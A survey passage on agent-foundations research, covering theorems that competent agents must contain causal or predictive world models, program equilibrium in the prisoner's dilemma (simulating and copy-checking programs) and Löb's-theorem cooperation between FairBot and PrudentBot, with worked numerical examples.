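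Wentworth acknowledged that this variant covers one narrow aspect of agents and reveals very little about world models. It also shows only that a better strategy exists, not that evolution or training would select it. The programme therefore began without a theorem showing that selected agents have world models. A couple of years later, one reviewer on the forum had seen little research on selection theorems.

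### A test for agency

A theorem about all agents needs a way to tell agents from other things. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues proposed that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2023.

In 2018, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg suggested that a system is an agent if assuming it has an objective gives a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition considers only what the system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may count as an agent. The rock stops the water well, but it is not an agent because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. The definition also fails for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of its behaviour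 is already too short to compress.

The thermostat is a harder case. If someone connected it to a cooler instead of a heater, it would switch on the cooler when the room got cold and make the room colder. It does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. The same goes for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but a policy that has been frozen after training usually would not adapt. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

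Their main worked example is a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses to go left or right, and with probability 0.25 it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only a tenth of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. It also goes left if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side.

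To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the causal graph, with a node for the mechanism behind each variable. In the example, the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which mechanisms respond.

Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from the means of getting it. If the mouse is equally likely to find cheese wherever it ends up, it stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The mouse's response to changes in the cheese can be explained without any further consequence, so the cheese is the utility.

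Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under strong conditions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and always break ties in the same way, and the experimenter must be able to replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule. Each agent must also have its own utility, which its decisions affect through the variables in the graph. When this last condition fails, the procedure can draw the wrong diagram. It merges a person and a robot that share one utility into a single agent, and it misses an agent whose choices affect its own utility only because another agent anticipates its policy. The diagram also depends on which variables the experimenter includes, so if the graph leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position looks like its goal.

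The test exposed a weakness in the group's earlier work on causal influence diagrams. Everitt and colleagues' redesigned recommender maximises clicks predicted by a model of the user, and their diagram showed no incentive to influence the user's opinions. But if engineers train the model on past clicks, a change in how people react to posts would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the system's policy. By Kenton and colleagues' test, such a system influences opinions in a goal-directed way. They concluded that the earlier graphical tests are reliable only if the mechanisms of all non-decision variables stay the same when other mechanisms change.

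### Robust agents and causal models

An agent that adapts to changes in its world presumably knows something about how that world works. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved how much it must know. ICLR accepted the paper and gave it an honourable mention in its outstanding paper awards.

Their agent makes one decision in an environment described by a causal influence diagram. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best policy. Let $\sigma$ be a change to the environment, $\pi_\sigma$ the agent's policy after the change and $\pi^*_\sigma$ the best policy. The agent must satisfy

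$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

for every $\sigma$ in a large set. If $\delta = 0$, the agent's policies determine the full causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. If $\delta$ is small, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$, and which may leave out weak causal links.

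The theorem has several assumptions:

- The changes include resetting any variable, shifting or flipping its value, hiding some of the agent's observations, and choosing among such changes at random.
- The agent knows which change has taken place, but gets no chance to retrain.
- Its decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. This is true of diagnosis and most prediction, but not of most control problems.
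- No single policy is best in every version of the environment.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions. For example, a variable that alters how widely the utility varies but never its average would leave no trace in the agent's choices.

A choice between two treatments shows how the proof works. Suppose a doctor must choose between an antibiotic, which cures only bacterial infections, and an antiviral drug, which cures only viral ones. The doctor cannot see which infection the patient has. A cure is worth 1 and a failure 0. An experimenter wants to know the probability $r$ that an unvaccinated patient's infection is bacterial, but can observe only the doctor's choices.

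The experimenter invents a ward in which a patient is an ordinary unvaccinated one with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise certainly has a viral infection. The antibiotic then works with probability $\alpha r$, and the antiviral with probability $1 - \alpha r$. As $\alpha$ rises, an optimal doctor switches to the antibiotic when the two are equal:

$$\alpha r = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{1}{2\alpha}$$

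A doctor who switches at $\alpha = 0.625$ reveals that $r = 0.8$. The experimenter then vaccinates patients and repeats the test. If the doctor now switches at about 0.833, then $r = 0.6$ for these patients. Vaccinating them changed the chance of a bacterial infection, so the graph needs an arrow from vaccination to infection. Merely observing fewer bacterial infections among vaccinated patients would not have shown this.

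A doctor with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch slightly early or late, at any $\alpha$ from about 0.594 to 0.656. The experimenter would then estimate $r$ to be between 0.76 and 0.84. The general proof repeats this procedure, starting with the variables that affect the utility directly and working back through their causes. Richens and Everitt also ran the method on 1,000 small random environments to see how its errors grew with the agent's regret.

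Surprisingly, one decision can reveal even causal links between variables that the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a low-regret policy for any utility over the same variables. Together, these results make learning to adapt equivalent to learning the causal model, so both have the same limits. In their conference slides, Richens and Everitt describe a medical assistant trained on records of people who took painkillers when they felt ill. One user takes them all the time for recurring headaches. The assistant can diagnose that user reliably only if its training data were enough to determine what causes what.

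### General agents and predictive models

A year after the causal theorem, Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (ICML 2025) that even a "model-free" agent, which learns what to do without learning an explicit model, must learn one implicitly to become good at a wide range of long tasks. Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an intelligent machine needs no internal representation because the world is its own best model, and many developers have since built capable model-free agents.

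They assume an environment with finitely many states. The agent can observe every state and can reach each one from any other. The probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ never changes. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either at once, on the next step or eventually. Harder goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either carry out a series of repairs in order or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

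The agent can be suboptimal, but its chance of achieving each goal up to depth $n$ must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. For example, if $\delta$ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

To extract the model, an algorithm gives the agent artificial goals and observes its actions. Suppose a robot must try 100 times to pick up a cup, returning to the table before each attempt, and succeeds with probability 0.3 each time. The algorithm lets it choose between two goals, succeeding at most $r$ times or succeeding more than $r$ times, and the robot's actions show which one it is pursuing. When $r$ is small, the second goal is more likely to be met. An optimal robot switches goals when $r$ reaches the median number of successes, 30, which implies that the probability of success on each attempt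 is between about 0.297 and 0.307. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, so its choices give a wider range.

Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives estimates $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ with errors of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with a true probability of 0.5, the bound works out as follows.

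| | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Goals up to depth 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Goals up to depth 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have an accurate model if it can maintain that rate on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 1,001 and $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability. A generally competent agent may therefore know nothing about rare accidents.

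An agent also doesn't need a world model if it only pursues goals for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that one can't infer anything about the environment's transition probabilities from even the best such agent's policy.

They tested a simplified algorithm on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, giving some agents longer records than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any $\delta$ below 1. The algorithm still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is good evidence that the method works even when agents fail at some goals, although a 20-state environment is tiny.

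The 2024 theorem covers an agent with one goal that has to cope with changes in its environment, while the 2025 theorem covers an agent with many goals in an environment that never changes. Richens and colleagues show that coping with changes takes more knowledge. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other, until someone intervenes on one of them.

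### Does the agent use the model?

Both theorems make strong assumptions about the agent. No one has shown that a real system has low regret under every local change to its environment. Richens and Everitt reply that an agent that handles fewer changes should still reveal part of the causal model. They also argue that telling an agent about each change makes its task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least the same knowledge to adapt. They expected the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, and Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it to such sequential problems in 2025.

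Another complaint about the 2025 theorem's artificial goals is that asking an agent to bet on whether an action will succeed more than 30 times in 100 comes close to asking it for the probability, so it is not very surprising that an agent that always bets well knows the odds. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only a small set of goals, that these are simple navigation tasks, and that other sets probably work too. The theorem would be more informative about ordinary agents if someone proved it for goals that people actually give them.

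A more basic objection is that the proofs show only that someone who can query the policy can work out the model, not that the agent "contains" it in any stronger sense. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the 2025 theorem, even though nothing in it makes predictions or plans. Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety* (2026), stresses that the causal theorem leaves open whether or how the agent represents the model. Richens and colleagues accept this for their own theorem, claiming only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

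They reply that the information is useful wherever it comes from. A neural network computes its policy from its internal activity, so the information must be somewhere in the network, which gives researchers who look for world models there a reason to expect one. A supervisor could also extract the model and use it to check the agent's plans, even without access to the network's internals. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Researchers would still have to examine a particular system's internals to show that it plans with a model.

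The extracted model also describes the true environment rather than the agent's beliefs about it, and the two agree only because the agent is competent. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm recovers an agent's own beliefs if the agent acts nearly optimally according to them, but this assumes that it has beliefs of the right kind. The experimenter must also know the agent's goal because, as Levine notes, without further assumptions the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. The causal proof allows unlimited exact queries, but Levine lists as an unsolved problem how many experiments it would take if each one revealed only a single action sampled from the policy.

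### Agents that must remember

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never randomises. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. Its agent may choose actions at random and does not know which of several environments it is in, so it has to infer this from experience and remember it.

Imagine a robot that works in two warehouses with identical junctions. The exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A robot that does well in both must have something different in its memory when it arrives at the junction. Yamin and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions of memory states to 1 for distributions that never overlap. They proved that the distance is at least

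$$1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i}\,g}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most that the robot falls short of the best possible value, $\rho$ is the minimum chance that a good robot passes through the junction, and $t_i$ is the time it gets there in warehouse $i$. The discount factor is $\gamma$, and $g$ is the cost of a wrong turn. If the robot always reaches the junction at step 10, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $g = 1$, the distance is at least 0.78.

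The robot could meet this requirement by remembering only "left" or "right", which is far less than a world model. Yamin and colleagues' second theorem adds a set of test goals whose values depend only on what happens next. If the memory is good enough to predict the value of every action for all these goals, a decoder can recover the local transition probabilities from it. But a memory that predicts all those values already contains most of what the decoder recovers. The first theorem is more informative because it derives a fact about memory from performance alone. The extension to partial observation is also limited, since the only thing hidden from the agent is which environment it is in, and that never changes during an episode. Yamin and colleagues illustrated both theorems in a small grid world.

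### What counted as a result

On the forum, a well-posed question or a sound criticism counted as a contribution. Wentworth's 2021 post proposed a programme and invited others to carry it out. *Understanding Selection Theorems* discusses the coherence theorems without giving their proofs, and several posts explain or repair the 1970 theorem. The DeepMind researchers instead settled on a definition of competence, stated every assumption and proved a theorem that others could check. The two world-model papers also included an algorithm and a small experiment.

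Their theorems supply only part of what Wentworth asked for. They show that a competent agent must have a world model, but not that training or evolution produces competent agents. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments rewards an agent for learning a causal model, but that the agent will fail to learn one if its data are not enough to determine the causal structure. The theorems also do not show what data structure holds the model, which was one of Wentworth's opening questions.

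The conference authors had read the forums. Both world-model papers cite Wentworth's criticism of the good regulator theorem when explaining what their own results add. Kenton and colleagues discuss definitions of agency from Alignment Forum posts by Alex Flint, Richard Ngo and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant. They say their own definition closely matches Garrabrant's idea of agents as ways for the future to influence the past. They stated their definition in Pearl's language of causal models, which referees at an AI journal already knew.

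## Program equilibrium in economics and computer science

The theorems on world models concern one agent and its environment. If the environment includes another program that can read the agent's code, it also matters whether the two will cooperate. In 1984, 25 years before LessWrong existed, the economist Preston McAfee showed how such programs could cooperate. Several academics rediscovered his result before LessWrong's members did.

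### Programs that recognise themselves

In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) tried to make sense of Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two perfectly rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, knowing that the other will too. To avoid a debate about free will, Howard replaced the players with computer programs in an imaginary tournament where each program would receive its opponent's code as data. Howard credited the idea to Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with code numbers written on their foreheads.

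If two programs each run the other's code before choosing a move, neither ever finishes, as in the matching pennies example. Howard's alternative, MIRROR, avoids this by only comparing texts. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. As before, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 1. Each defector gets 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR gets 2 in four games against its copies and 1 in five games against defectors, for a total of 13.

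Howard used a standard trick from mathematical logic to write a 37-line BASIC program that recognises itself. A program that contained a full copy of its own text would also need a copy of that copy, and so on. Howard's program avoids this by having its first half consist of instructions and its second half store only the text of those instructions as data. The program checks its opponent against the stored text twice, once for each half.

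As the paper was going to press, Howard learned that McAfee had already obtained the result in an unpublished paper. The economist Ariel Rubinstein presented it again in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), a book of lectures.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave the idea its present name in *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), published in the journal *Games and Economic Behavior*. Tennenholtz had in mind the software agents that were beginning to act for people online, such as eBay's automatic bidders. The paper builds on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

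Tennenholtz starts with any game that has finitely many players and strategies. Each player submits a program, which can read all the others and then outputs a strategy, possibly a random one. The programming language has no loops, so every program stops. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match and the other program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1.

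Tennenholtz extended this to other games with a folk theorem, a type of result that game theorists already knew from repeated games. Let $s_i$ be player $i$'s strategy, $s_{-i}$ the strategies of all the other players and $u_i$ player $i$'s payoff. The worst that the others can do to player $i$, if player $i$ responds as well as possible, is

$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

According to the theorem, a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when some combination of strategies produces it and every player $i$ gets at least $v_i$. To achieve these payoffs, all players submit the same program, which lists everyone's agreed strategy and a punishment for each deviator. The programs play the agreed strategies if their texts match, but if one player's text differs, the others hold that player to $v_i$. Rubinstein's book had also included a folk theorem for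 such games.

In the prisoner's dilemma $v_i$ is 1 for both players, so the theorem also allows some lopsided agreements, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, for average payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4. The exploited player accepts this because any other program would bring permanent defection and a payoff of 1. If the other player cooperated only 40% of the time, the exploited player would get 0.8 and do better by defecting. Players can therefore use the theorem to find which agreements they could enforce, but not to choose among them.

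### Programs that may run forever

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) lifted the ban on loops and allowed any program, but reduced players' payoffs according to how long their programs ran. If a program takes $t$ steps, its player's payoff is multiplied by $\delta^t$, where $\delta$ is slightly below 1, so a player whose program never stops gets nothing. With $\delta = 1 - 10^{-12}$, a billion steps reduce the payoff by about 0.1%. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, presented the paper at TARK in 2009.

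Fortnow's programs still recognise an agreed partner by its text, but they simulate any other program to find its move, then choose the reply that gives it the lowest payoff. A program that deviates and runs forever to avoid this punishment earns zero.

The method even works in a game that has no ordinary Nash equilibrium. Two players each name an integer. The player with the larger number wins 100, and each gets 50 if the numbers are equal. Whatever one player does, the other can gain by naming bigger numbers. In Fortnow's equilibrium, each program names 1 if it recognises its partner. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, adds 1 to the answer and names the result. Both players get almost 50, and a player who deviates gets nothing.

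Fortnow also showed how two programs can coordinate their random choices. Each player includes a random string of bits in its program, and both programs combine the two strings to select a pair of actions. Neither player can bias the selection, because the other player's string is random. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who had posed the grain of truth problem, and two co-authors had achieved similar coordination using abstract "commitment devices" instead of programs.

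### One extra space

Trivial differences between the players' copy-checking programs make both defect. This happens if one player adds a space, or if one writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other writes "if the programs match, cooperate, otherwise defect". Howard had noticed the problem with spaces in 1988 and remarked that people, too, often cooperate only within groups that barely differ. Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, later designed a program that recognises similar programs as well as identical ones.

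Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a program text. Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026) that this is much harder for people who write complicated programs independently and at different times. Oesterheld recalls that in an early tournament of such programs, held on LessWrong, many entrants searched their opponent's code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

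### Simulation that stops

Oesterheld returned to the idea of running the opponent's code. The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) makes one small change to stop the endless loop:

1. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy what it does.

Suppose two copies meet and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The first has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs the second, which also has a 5% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs the first again. The average number of runs, including the original, is

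$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon} = 20$$

The chain ends with probability 1, and the chance that it takes more than 100 runs is about 0.6%. The last run cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so the two programs always cooperate.

Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program gets 0 in the 5% of games in which it cooperates unconditionally and 1 in the rest. Its average of 0.95 is only slightly below the mutual defection payoff of 1. The defector averages 1.10 but would get 2 by cooperating. Cooperating directly lowers the opponent's own payoff by 1, but it also makes Oesterheld's program 95 percentage points more likely to cooperate, which adds 1.9 on average. With these payoffs, two copies of the program are in equilibrium for any $\varepsilon$ above 0 and up to 1/2. With a slightly larger reward for mutual cooperation, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*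 puts the upper limit at 2/3.

With a smaller $\varepsilon$, the program loses less to defectors but takes longer to run. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, its average payoff against a defector is 0.999, but it needs 1,000 runs on average against its own copy. A compiler that could detect in advance that the chain must end in cooperation could avoid most of these runs.

Extra spaces no longer matter, because the program responds only to what its opponent does. It also doesn't have to analyze the opponent's code, so the opponent could be a large neural network. Oesterheld compared it to tit for tat, with the blind cooperation as the first round and the simulation as the opponent's last move. In the same way, any strategy for a repeated game that depends only on the opponent's last move can become a program for a single game.

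The program can't take advantage of an opponent that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when defecting would have earned 3. Oesterheld told Filan that the weakness is hard to fix and may matter less than it seems. A player might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with the first. The second program would then punish any program that exploits the first.

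A game theorist who saw Oesterheld's later work at AAAI found it strange that nobody had defined robustness formally. Nash equilibrium doesn't distinguish the fragile copy-checker from the simulating program, because each is in equilibrium with a copy of itself. Oesterheld agrees that the preference for the simulating program is based on intuition and concrete examples.

Essentially the same program had appeared in a forum comment in 2013, before it was published in a journal. Jessica Taylor, who helped develop reflective oracles at MIRI, had also described a version that consults an oracle instead of running the opponent's program. Oesterheld's paper, which cites Taylor's comment, appeared in *Theory and Decision*, the journal that had published Howard's paper thirty years earlier.

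### Three or more players

Oesterheld's program works poorly against two opponents. If three players each simulate both of the others with probability 0.95, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process has only about a 5% chance of ever stopping. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer found a way to keep the simulations from multiplying indefinitely in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), which AAAI published in 2025.

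Each of their programs receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below $\varepsilon$. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players, itself included, on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Every simulation has a lower count than the program that started it, so the process ends. The programs in effect play an imaginary repeated game in which they can see every earlier round. They must store the results of their simulations, because repeating them would make the expected running time infinite when $\varepsilon$ is small.

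The payoffs the programs can achieve depend on whether they all see the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for the case where they do. It covers any payoffs the players could reach together, even by coordinating their random choices, as long as each player $i$ gets strictly more than $v_i$.

Their example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces shows that the theorem fails without shared random numbers. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. Pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Since 10 is more than 9, Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium in which all three cooperate. But suppose pirate 1's program defects three quarters of the time. The other two programs can each independently detect this at most three quarters of the time, so both hire lawyers in only 9/16 of games. Pirate 1 then averages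 10.75, and no other punishment brings the average down to 10.

Cooper and colleagues proved that no program that uses its opponents' code only by running it can secure full cooperation here, under a mild condition that rules out running forever as a punishment. They characterised the equilibria of their own programs almost exactly, and showed that the programs satisfy a folk theorem if the amount each player's action adds to each payoff doesn't depend on what the others do. Which equilibria other simulating programs can reach remains an open question.

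Some of those programs do better. Suppose player 1 can keep \$3 or send it to player 2, who receives \$6 and can either return \$4 or keep everything. Player 2 can submit a program that always returns the \$4, while player 1 submits one that simulates player 2's program twice and sends the money only if both simulations return the \$4. If player 1's program ran only one simulation, player 2 could raise its average payoff from \$2 to \$2.25 by keeping everything a quarter of the time, but with two simulations the same change would lower its average payoff to about \$1.69.

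### Two names for one idea

LessWrong's members had independently proved that the copy-checking program is the best reply to itself. They called the result "quining cooperation", after "quine", the programmers' word for a program that prints its own text. In 2012 Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote there as cousin_it, told them in *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"* that academics had found the result first. He listed papers by Tennenholtz, by Fortnow, and by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, who use arithmetical formulas in place of programs. Fortnow's method for coordinating random choices resembled an idea of Benja Fallenstein's. Slepnev admitted to "a mini-crisis of faith, and a new appreciation of academia".

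According to the comments, Slepnev had searched the literature earlier but without the right keywords. Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician, had searched at Slepnev's request and found nothing either. Slepnev later came across Fortnow's paper by accident, probably while looking for work on decisions with limited computing time. One commenter thought the best way to learn a field's keywords was to spend time with a research group, which is hard for people who teach themselves from books.

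Academics had also missed one another's work. Howard learned of McAfee's paper only at the last moment, and Slepnev's list included neither Howard nor McAfee. Tennenholtz mentioned Howard only briefly, in the closing discussion. But later researchers could find and cite journal papers. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credited Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it. A game theorist would have had little chance of finding the forum's proof, because it went by a name no economist used.

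Slepnev knew of no academic counterpart to a newer idea from the forum, in which programs cooperate because each can prove that the other will.

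## Cooperation by mathematical proof, from a forum to a logic journal

Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other depend on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1955. In 2019 the same journal published Andrew Critch's article on such programs. Most of the ideas behind the article came from LessWrong and a MIRI workshop.

### Löb's theorem

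A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), which deals with whole numbers. Numbers can encode strings of symbols, including programs and proofs, so PA can also express statements about what a program does and what PA itself can prove. In provability logic, which studies statements about what can be proved, $\Box P$ means "PA can prove $P$".

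Bailitis, in a memo on checking Löb's theorem by computer, lists four rules from which it follows:

- If PA proves $P$, then PA also proves $\Box P$.
- PA proves that if $P$ is provable, then $\Box P$ is provable too.
- PA proves that if "$P$ implies $Q$" and $P$ are both provable, then so is $Q$.
- For any sentence $P$, there is a sentence $\Psi$ that PA proves equivalent to "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $P$".

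The statement $\Box P \to P$, "if $P$ is provable, then $P$", is true for every $P$ because PA proves only true things. By Löb's theorem, however, PA proves this statement only when it also proves $P$.

The proof uses the self-referring sentence $\Psi$ from the last rule. Assume that PA proves $\Box P \to P$.

1. Suppose for a moment that $\Psi$ is provable. Then "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $P$" is provable, because $\Psi$ is equivalent to it.
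2. If $\Psi$ is provable, PA can also prove that it is. Together with step 1, this makes $P$ provable.
3. By the assumption, $P$ is then true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if $\Psi$ is provable, then $P$. This is what $\Psi$ means, so PA has now proved $\Psi$.
5. So $\Psi$ really is provable, and $P$ follows by step 4.

If $\Psi$ contained the word "true" instead of "provable", a similar argument would prove any statement, which is Curry's paradox. Löb's argument avoids the paradox because step 3 depends on the assumption.

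Let $P$ be the false statement 0 = 1. Then $\Box P \to P$ means that PA never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency. This is a case of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states for all sufficiently strong systems of this type.

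### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues call their basic program FairBot. It cooperates if PA can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it never gets the payoff of 0.

When two FairBots meet, each is looking for a proof that the other will cooperate, and it seems that neither can find one first. Both defecting looks as consistent as both cooperating. Löb's theorem settles the matter. Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. PA can prove each of the following lines:

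1. $\Box B \to A$. The first FairBot's code makes it cooperate if $B$ is provable.
2. $\Box A \to B$. The second FairBot's code does the same for $A$.
3. $(\Box A \land \Box B) \to (A \land B)$. This combines lines 1 and 2.
4. $\Box(A \land B) \to (\Box A \land \Box B)$. Anyone who can prove both statements together can prove each separately.
5. $\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$. This follows from lines 3 and 4.
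6. $A \land B$. This follows from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

PA proves that both cooperate, so each FairBot finds its proof and cooperates. A FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects by default, so cooperation and defection only seemed symmetric.

The derivation needs only lines 1 and 2, which hold however the programmers wrote the code, so the programs don't have to be copies. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each wrote a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, McAfee as a formula of mathematical logic and Howard in BASIC. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) points out that those two programs would have defected against each other, whereas FairBots written in the same two languages would cooperate. The FairBots can also use different formal systems, if the systems have enough in common for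 the argument above to work.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. PrudentBot corrects this with a second test. It cooperates with an opponent only if

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

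PA+1 is PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs the stronger system to recognise FairBot as a suitable partner. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires knowing that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove about itself. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copy.

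These are the payoffs when each program in the left column meets each program in the top row, with the left-hand program's payoff first.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

- FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other and with their own copies. PA+1 proves that both of them defect against DefectBot, so PrudentBot's second test is passed in advance. That leaves the same circle of proofs as between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem closes it in the same way.
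- FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because it is easy to prove that CooperateBot cooperates.
- PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which fails the second test by cooperating even with DefectBot.
- FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates.
- The remaining four cells involve only CooperateBot and DefectBot, which ignore their opponents.

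Barasz and colleagues argue that it is a fault to cooperate with something that cooperates unconditionally. Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could in principle mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so it technically counts as a CooperateBot. Nobody thinks the person should repay the virus by going out and infecting friends. The example shows that people do not owe cooperation to everything that happens to benefit them. It is less convincing when someone designed the opponent to be generous.

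### Working out who cooperates

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and towards simpler modal agents. In principle, the agents search an infinite space of proofs, but a short calculation based on Kripke semantics gives the outcome of any game between two of them.

The calculation proceeds in levels, starting at 0. At each level, $\Box P$ counts as true if $P$ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every statement of the form $\Box P$ is true there. A modal agent's move depends only on statements inside a box, so its move at each level can be calculated from lower levels, which removes the circularity.

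FairBot against DefectBot is the simplest case. FairBot cooperates if $\Box$("DefectBot cooperates") is true. At level 0 this formula is automatically true, so FairBot cooperates. At level 1 it is false, because DefectBot defected at level 0, so FairBot defects there and at every later level. Two FairBots both cooperate at level 0, so they also cooperate at level 1 and at every later level.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
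|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
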